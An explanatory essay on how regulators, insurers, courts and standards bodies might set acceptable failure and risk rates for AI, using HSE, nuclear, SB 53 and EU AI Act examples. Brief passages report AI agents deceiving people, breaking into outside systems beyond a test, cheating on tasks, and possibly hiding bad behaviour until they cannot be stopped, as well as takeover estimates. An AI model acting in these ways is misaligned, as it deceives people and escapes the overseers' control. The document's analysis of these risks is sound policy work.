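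Preparing a good fix takes longer than distributing it. The ChatGPT update that cut bad replies about suicide by 65 percent is dated 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the version OpenAI compared it with. Developers also can't read the logs of people who have downloaded a model to their own computers, or make them install a correction. Gray Swan tested four downloadable models for cheating and found rates from 16.6 to 44.1 percent.

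## Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

Most chatbot failures that evaluators count each do limited damage, and the developer can correct the model afterwards. AI developers also worry about failures that might happen only once and kill many people. An average failure rate is a poor guide to such failures, as it was for the imaginary dam that would kill either nobody or a whole town. Regulators who want to limit societal risk therefore have to consider the size of accidents as well as the average.

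### How often, and how many

They often use an FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly chance | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Fire | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Explosion | 300 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

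Each figure in the last column is the chance of that accident plus the chances of all the deadlier ones. An analyst plots these figures against the number of deaths. The plant's expected toll is 0.026 deaths a year, and more than half of it comes from the explosion, the rarest accident.

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant's estimated chance is about 1 in 6,700, so it passes. If it had a second fire risk as large as its first, the chance would rise to 1 in 4,000 and the plant would fail.

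The limit comes from a single case. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials studied the risk that the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. Elected politicians therefore chose this level, but they did so while deciding whether to keep existing plants open. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

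HSE is stricter about new housing beside a hazardous plant, because refusing planning permission costs less than altering an existing plant. It advises against most housing where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its usual limit for the public.

Extending the limit to accidents of other sizes requires choosing how much rarer a deadlier accident has to be. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, HSE's figure implies a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites long required an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. They allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill 100 or more.

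### Should deaths in a disaster count for more?

The Dutch rule treats one disaster that kills a thousand people as much worse than a thousand separate road deaths, and its defenders mostly point to harm beyond the deaths. A disaster can kill the doctors, employers and relatives who would have helped the survivors, and fill every hospital in the area. It can also bankrupt the insurers who owe money for rebuilding, as the Chicago fire of 1871 did. Estimates for rare accidents are also less reliable, which is a reason to leave a larger safety margin.

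The main objection to giving disaster deaths extra weight is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a crowd. Suppose a regulator can spend £10 million to prevent either ten deaths in separate accidents or an average of five deaths in disasters. If it counts each disaster death three times, it will choose to prevent the disasters, and on average five more people will die.

Avoiding disasters can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose a village of 100 people must choose between the certain death of one particular resident and a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the option that shares the risk equally is also the one that could kill the whole village.

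Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor measure of an accident's wider effects. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 killed nobody at the time but helped stop the growth of American nuclear power. On this view, analysts should estimate the wider damage directly instead of giving extra weight to each death. This approach seems right for disasters from which a society can recover. It works much less well for an event that might kill everyone because, unlike any number of separate accidents, such an event would also prevent all future lives.

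### The American nuclear goals

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent several years deciding how safe reactors should be. Its 1986 policy statement set two numerical goals. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 1 in 2,000, and their risk of dying from cancer about 1 in 500, so the goals came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

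The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they considered it too small a share to add significant risk to the neighbours' lives. Like HSE's lower boundary, the figure relies on a comparison with everyday risks, and no calculation shows that the limit should be 0.1 percent rather than 0.2 percent.

Both numbers limit risk to an individual, so they do not cap total deaths. A plant with a million people within ten miles could meet the cancer goal while causing two expected deaths a year, but a plant with 5,000 people in that area could cause only 0.01. The commission said that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, but it gave no figure.

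In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations and to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers. Dropping that assumption would make it easier for a plant to meet the cancer goal, even if the 0.1 percent stayed the same.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's law on the most advanced AI models, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a number of victims close to HSE's but no frequency. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as help with chemical, biological, radiological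 or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime, and loss of control.

The law does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as material, or how likely it can be before a company must hold a model back. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025) noted that the bill, which then set the threshold at 100 deaths, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans. Lawmakers later lowered the threshold to 50, which brought smaller disasters within the definition.

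SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The state may therefore learn that a company considers a catastrophe likely, but it has no legal limit to compare with the company's estimate. A company could estimate that its yearly chance of killing more than 50 people was 1 in 100, or 50 times HSE's limit, and still comply with SB 53 by following its framework and reporting the risk truthfully.

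### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, rather than limits on risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

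OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

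Anthropic's thresholds also trigger stricter safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied a higher level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The practical advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can act on it without estimating the chance of an attack, since evaluators can test an ability before anyone has misused it.

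The drawback is that an ability is only part of a risk. HSE distinguishes a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, the chance that the harm happens. A tank holding 20 tonnes of chlorine is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but a much smaller risk in the desert. A capability threshold measures the hazard. The risk from GPT-6 Astra also depends on how many criminals can access it, how well the safeguards work, and how quickly other companies repair their software.

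Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that safeguards are hard to calibrate when nobody has linked them to a particular harm. They also criticise developers for judging a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, because that baseline keeps moving. If each model adds 10 percent to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high.

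Developers also tend to judge each kind of risk separately without adding them up. A company that accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five sources would be accepting a total yearly chance of almost 1 in 200. Stanley and colleagues found that engineers made the same mistake at chemical plants.

### Safety cases

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. The company then turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led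 to 167 deaths.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published two months later, the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them when staff use them, and guards against misuse after release.

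A safety case can't be stronger than the claim it supports. When an aircraft manufacturer argues that a given failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a reviewer can look for errors in the calculation. If a company argues only that it has sufficiently minimised the risk, a reviewer can check the safeguards but not whether they are sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described another problem, that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities.

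### Proposals for explicit limits

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start with a risk tolerance, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would be very lenient by the standards of other industries, but it is only an illustration.

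The developer would then work backwards from the tolerance to measurable thresholds. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a set level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If the company could not reach that level, it would have to stop development until it could. A more capable model needs stronger safeguards to stay within the same tolerance, so the company can't loosen its safeguards without openly changing the tolerance.

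Campos and colleagues say that no AI developer sets an explicit tolerance of this kind. Companies still choose one implicitly through their safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the tolerance through a democratic process.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more cautious about numbers. They recommend wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. They also cover gradual harms, such as large-scale discrimination, that a limit on deaths in a single event would miss. They leave the final red lines to others, and warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

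Suppose five groups a year try to use AI in a biological attack, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and one success in five kills at least 50 people. The yearly chance of such an attack is then about 1 in 1,000. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 lies inside that range, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the risk is tolerable.

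Engineers in older industries can check their calculations against experience. The world's nuclear power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one in 10,000. Loss of control of an AI system has no comparable record, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so estimates of its likelihood rest largely on expert judgement.

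This is a strong objection to using a precise limit to approve models. It is a weaker objection to stating a limit at all, because the uncertainty would not matter if every credible estimate were far above the limit.

### Learning from accidents people survive

Societies came to live with cars, fires, medicines and electricity after many accidents, and they survived each one and could respond to it. Thalidomide led to stricter drug laws, and the Triangle factory fire led to rules on exits. Starr's account of how risk and benefit come into balance depends on this survival, since a society can't correct a technology after an accident that destroys the society.

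Many disasters that count as catastrophic under SB 53 are survivable in this sense. The lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people, and cities responded by installing barriers. A country could learn from an AI disaster of that size, terrible as it would be, much as countries learned from theatre fires. The analogy with older technologies fails for events that would destroy people's ability to respond.

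A clean record can't replace that experience. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 years without one, and AI systems change too quickly for even ten years to count as one experiment.

Near misses are the best substitute for learning from actual disasters. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after its model reached outside systems. But near misses help only if small failures resemble large ones. Some researchers fear that a capable AI system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, which would leave few warnings to learn from.

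### An estimate far above any limit

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

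On a podcast a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

A 10 percent yearly chance of takeover is 500 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Even if Christiano's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would be five times the limit. If a takeover killed one person in ten, the average person's risk of death would be 1 percent a year, a hundred times what HSE tolerates for a member of the public.

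His evidence is stronger on how capable AI may soon be than on whether it would seize power. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example of AI behaviour, in which a Claude agent in a British government safety evaluation posted malicious code to a public software site, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The agent deceived people to complete a task, which is still a long way from taking over a country.

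The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. In a 2025 essay they added that powerful AI would spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If so, trial and error could work for AI much as it did for cars. AI's rapid progress since then makes this harder to rely on, though rapid gains in ability do not by themselves show that institutions will fail.

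Some forecasters have given much lower figures than Christiano. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. Spread evenly over the 78 years, the lower figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, but about five times the limit that the same rule would imply for 1,000 deaths, let alone for extinction.

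## Who could set an acceptable failure rate for AI

The EU's AI Act already in effect leaves companies to decide how much risk from an AI system is acceptable. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring credit and running safety equipment in critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system, usually the company that sells it, must take precautions until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The law does not say who makes that judgement or what level of risk is acceptable.

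### What the law leaves open

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a company must set thresholds before it tests an AI system, but it can choose them itself. The consolidated text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces, requires tests to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Two companies with similar hiring tools could choose error rates of 1 percent and 5 percent, and the text gives an inspector no figure for deciding which is right.

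The article also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, it does not apply the test of acceptability to a risk that no reasonable change would reduce. HSE, by contrast, treats an intolerable risk that nobody can reduce as a reason to stop the activity.

EU lawmakers disagreed about how much weight companies should give to cost when reducing the risks of AI. The Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost, while the European Parliament wanted a test of reasonableness that weighed costs against benefits. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the drafts and argues that the Commission's wording would tempt companies to stop wherever it suited them, because every company has to stop somewhere and the rule gave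 no principle for deciding where. Under the final text, companies must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which still leaves out cost, and must separately strike an "appropriate balance" between precautions.

No company has to comply with the Act's high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

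One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management (how a company organises its work), appeared in October 2026. The others are unfinished.

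The standard for Article 9 is still a draft, and DIN, the German standards body, was collecting comments on it until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to write objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If that wording survives, providers will decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Article 9 does not assign to anyone.

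General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules. Under the EU's voluntary code for the most capable of these models, developers also define their own criteria for accepting risk. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says tolerance depends on the use, and that companies, industries, communities and policy makers can all influence it.

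An acceptable failure rate could still come about in one of four ways, each with a precedent in an older technology. A regulator could set one, insurers and courts could push companies towards one, standards could determine one indirectly, or society could let people use AI systems and correct the systems as harm appears.

### A regulator fixes a number

Levy and Perl want governments to copy aviation, where regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Under their proposal, a public authority would first announce the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it must hold. For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. A tester would then check the system against that limit.

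The tester starts with images that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each, and records how much confidence the system gives to the likeliest wrong answer for each copy. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. Suppose the scores average 10 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the system chooses a wrong answer when its score reaches 50 percent. A score of 50 percent is eight standard deviations above the average, and the chance of one that high on a bell curve is below 1 in a quadrillion.

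The method's power comes from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, which is also its weakest assumption. A few thousand copies can show whether the middle of the distribution fits, but they give almost no evidence about what happens eight standard deviations out. Levy and Perl test whether the scores fit a bell curve and rescale them if they do not. For language models given sentences with typing errors, the scores often fail the test even after rescaling. In one check against an exact count, the method still came close, estimating that the model's answer held up 94.44 percent of the time when the true figure was 94.61 percent. That error, about 1 in 600, is small enough for checking a limit of 1 in 20 but far too large for checking a limit of 1 in a million.

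The tester then averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires a very large number of images at low failure rates. The table shows how many images a tester would need to reduce the margin to the limit itself, and how many independent trials without a failure would be enough under simple counting. Both columns use 99 percent confidence, so the counts are higher than the rule of three gives.

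| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failure, by simple counting | Images needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Levy and Perl use the last of these rates, per hour of driving, in a braking example that sets out the procedure but reports no measured result. Their test, however, measures failures per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough. A tighter formula would need fewer images, but this kind of test still seems unable to confirm a limit as strict as aviation's.

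A certificate would also cover only the conditions the authority named, and only accidental errors. The method is not meant to measure deliberate attacks, and random copies could miss a rare combination of conditions that reliably makes the system err.

The proposal is still attractive at looser limits. It requires the authority to state its value judgement in public instead of leaving it implicit in a company's design. A tester does not need to see how the model works, so an outsider can repeat the test on every new version and compare the results with the same limit. Levy and Perl add that a certified rate might become a benchmark in court.

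The main difficulty is choosing the rate. Aviation regulators started from the accident record of earlier airliners, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that AI has no such record in tasks such as emergency triage, and that there is no public consensus on an acceptable rate for them. They want governments to build that consensus through public deliberation, but say that no major jurisdiction has done so.

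### Insurers and courts set a price

An insurer can start work without a public consensus if it has an estimate of losses, and it can change the price when the estimate proves wrong. The factory mutuals made New England mills safer in this way, and two young companies are trying something similar with AI.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against AI tools performing worse than they did when Armilla first assessed them. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. Such a policy includes a failure rate, but only the insurer and the customer have agreed to it, and it is based on the product's initial performance rather than on what its users would accept. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with its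 own safety standard and audits, much as the fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

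Their caution makes sense, because insurers have few records of AI losses, and losses from one model are not independent. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. The insurers who went bankrupt after the Chicago fire had the same problem, because neighbouring wooden houses burned together.

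Courts can put a price on AI failures even where insurers will not. American judges sometimes decide whether a company was negligent by using a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. The company was negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could have been expected to prevent. Suppose an extra check on a chatbot's answers costs $1 million a year. The company may leave it out if it would prevent three injuries a year worth $100,000 each, but not if it would prevent 15. This is roughly HSE's test without the extra weight for safety, and it implies an acceptable failure rate that the court never has to state.

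Some liability rules are stricter. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the refund rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal did not consider how often the chatbot was right. Under a new EU product liability directive, people injured by defective software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026 will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

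A much larger case is starting in California, where the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, other developers will learn that such safeguards are inadequate, but not what rate of unauthorised attacks would have been tolerable, because the case concerns one episode.

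Courts move slowly and consider only harm that somebody can prove. A bank customer can point to missing money, but someone who took a chatbot's bad advice has to show what it said, that they relied on it, and that they would have done better without it.

### Standards and audits

HSE's inspectors mostly check for good practice, and an auditor of AI could do the same by checking whether a company had tested its model on known failures, limited what an agent can do without permission, and kept usable logs. A standards body can require all of this without deciding how many failures are acceptable, and it can revise its requirements more easily than a parliament can change a law.

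Standards writers can reasonably rely on good practice for lathe guards because they have a century of injuries to learn from. Writers of AI standards have only a few years of experience to draw on, much of it with models that companies have since replaced. Much of that experience also belongs to the companies that would have to follow the standards.

A good management process does not guarantee a safe product, because a company could document its risk criteria perfectly and still set them too loosely. The insurers who wrote the American electrical code had a financial reason to avoid loose rules, since they paid when buildings burned.

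Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the EU AI Act to give standards bodies a large say over acceptable risk, while most companies certified themselves. They argued that engineers on a committee lack the authority to settle questions about fundamental rights, and wanted regulators and the people affected to take part. The draft standard for Article 9 leaves the decision to each provider, so a committee doesn't choose for society, but the people affected gain no more say.

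### Adapting as harm appears

Societies dealt with fire and electricity partly by adding protections over time. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, uses both as models for AI and describes how hydrants, fire brigades, building codes, insulated wires and testing laboratories accumulated. Zaremba wrote it for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for similar work on AI, covering defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, independent testing of AI models, and research on how AI affects young people.

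The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to predict every failure. Better air filters in buildings would protect people from flu, and from an engineered virus whether or not an AI helped design it. Sweden's cable barriers similarly protect drivers whatever made them drift across the road.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience but disagree with Zaremba about how much time there is. Zaremba calls speed the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will take decades to reshape their work around AI, however fast the models improve. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

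Societies can take decades to adapt to a technology, as they did with electricity. Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882, insurers published a national wiring code 15 years later, and the code first required ground-fault protection in 1971. ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about hospitals and law firms, where rules and liability slow adoption. Their argument is weaker for advice that people seek at home, where they can use a new model without going through an institution.

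Zaremba's history also omits that insurers paid for much of this, because fires cost them money. No group with a comparable stake now pays for the harm that AI does, and a foundation that controls an AI developer is not a substitute for one. This approach also wouldn't help with a catastrophe that left nobody able to respond.

### Doubts about a single rate

Two recent papers suggest that a failure rate is the wrong thing to look for, or at least not enough. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully align a robot with human values if it keeps learning after people start using it, because people disagree about those values and change them, and engineers cannot encode every exception. Some misbehaviour will therefore remain, but they deny that being unavoidable is enough to make it acceptable.

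Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions. The harm the robot could do must be credibly limited, the decision to tolerate it must have a public justification, and people must be able to revise the decision. Two home robots might each make one mistake in 10,000 tasks, but if one spills coffee and the other hands over the wrong pills, only the first robot's mistakes are limited. The rate also doesn't show whether the harm falls on the owner or on a cleaner who had no say. Van Lier and colleagues illustrate the need for revision with playgrounds, where rising temperatures have made some equipment hot enough to burn children.

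Van Lier and colleagues' conditions are close to HSE's definition of a tolerable risk, but HSE also gives figures. Van Lier and colleagues don't say how limited the harm must be or who decides whether the justification is good enough. Mainly, they add a concern for who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it, which HSE's limits on individual risk cover only roughly.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a rate usually describes the wrong thing. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one category from another. They see safety as a property of the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and machines, so good scores for the parts do not establish it, and accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

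Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated a stall, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing pointed to the system's good record on a military aircraft, although the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots had not heard about. Levy and Perl cite the aviation industry's claim that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under its main standard. The 737 MAX crashes do not necessarily contradict that claim, because the software largely did what its designers had specified.

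One AI program chose American patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had spent less on care than other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A test of how well it predicted spending would have missed the problem.

But this is a reason to measure the whole system, not to avoid rates. Deaths per mile already reflect the effects of drivers, roads, cars and ambulances, and Waymo's injury rate reflects the behaviour of people who drive into its cars. Such rates are harder to obtain before release, when Levy and Perl want their certificate.

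### A medicines adviser, four ways

Suppose a company offers an AI that answers patients' questions about their medicines, such as whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A million people each ask it ten questions a year. The table shows how each approach would handle this case. The times are rough guesses based on how long similar work has taken.

| Approach | Who would fix the rate | From what data | How soon |
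|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A medicines agency such as the FDA | Pharmacists' error rates, trials with patients | Two or three years |
| Insurers and courts | Nobody directly; premiums and damages would influence it | Claims and lawsuits | A first premium in months, a reliable one after many years |
| Standards | Nobody; pharmacists and standards bodies would list precautions | Known drug interactions, past mistakes | One to three years |
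| Adaptation | Nobody | Reports of harm, the company's logs | Use starts at once, corrections may take years |

The regulator could start from the rate at which people make serious errors. In 2003 Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues published checks on 4,481 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies. They found 77 dispensing errors. Five were clinically important, which is about 1 in every 900 prescriptions. Dispensing drugs is a different task from answering questions, but the regulator could use this rate as the basis for a limit of 1 seriously wrong answer in 1,000.

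By the rule of three, the company could show that it met the limit if the adviser answered 3,000 typical questions without a serious error. A pharmacist who took five minutes to check each answer would need 250 hours, so the test would be cheap. But an adviser with half the error rate allowed by the limit would have only a 22 percent chance of passing, so a fair test would have to include more questions and allow a few serious errors.

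Such a test would leave out the patient, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. The regulator would therefore need a trial in which patients asked the AI questions and said what they would do next. The trial should compare them with patients without the AI, some of whom would ask a pharmacist and others nobody. If an AI exactly at the limit gave ten million answers a year, 10,000 of them would still be seriously wrong, and the regulator would have to defend that total as well as the rate.

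In Europe, the company itself would probably propose the acceptable failure rate. If regulators treated the adviser as a medical device, Article 9 would most likely apply from August 2028.

An insurer's costs would depend on how many injured patients filed claims. If 1 in 100 of the seriously wrong answers injured someone, at an average cost of $100,000, there would be 100 injuries and $10 million of harm a year. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, estimated that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. At that rate the insurer would face about two claims a year, or $200,000, which is 20 cents per patient. A $1 million safeguard that halved the injuries would prevent $5 million of harm but save the insurer only $100,000, so the insurer would have no reason to require it. The insurer would also need 50 years to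 receive 100 claims from this product. One widely reported lawsuit might change the company's behaviour more than the premium would.

Pharmacists could write down good practice fairly soon, because they already know many of the dangers. The AI adviser should ask about other medicines, allergies, kidney disease and pregnancy before it answers, show the official leaflet, and pass questions about certain drugs to a person. An auditor could check in days whether a new version does these things. The list would prevent familiar mistakes but might miss new ones, such as agreeing with a patient who insists that a double dose is safe.

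If nobody set any conditions, doctors would have to notice the harm, and that would be hard. Suppose 2,000 of the million users would go to hospital with a drug reaction in an ordinary year. A hundred extra injuries would raise that to 2,100. The count would vary by about 45 from year to year by chance alone, so the increase would be barely detectable even if hospitals recorded every case and knew who had used the adviser.

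Regulators usually would not know when an AI's advice had contributed to an injury. Officials caught the problem with RotaShield, the withdrawn rotavirus vaccine, because doctors could see which infants had been vaccinated, but a doctor treating a stomach bleed has no record of what the patient asked an AI the week before. Medicines agencies could add a question about AI advice to the forms doctors use to report drug reactions, even before anyone agrees on an acceptable failure rate.
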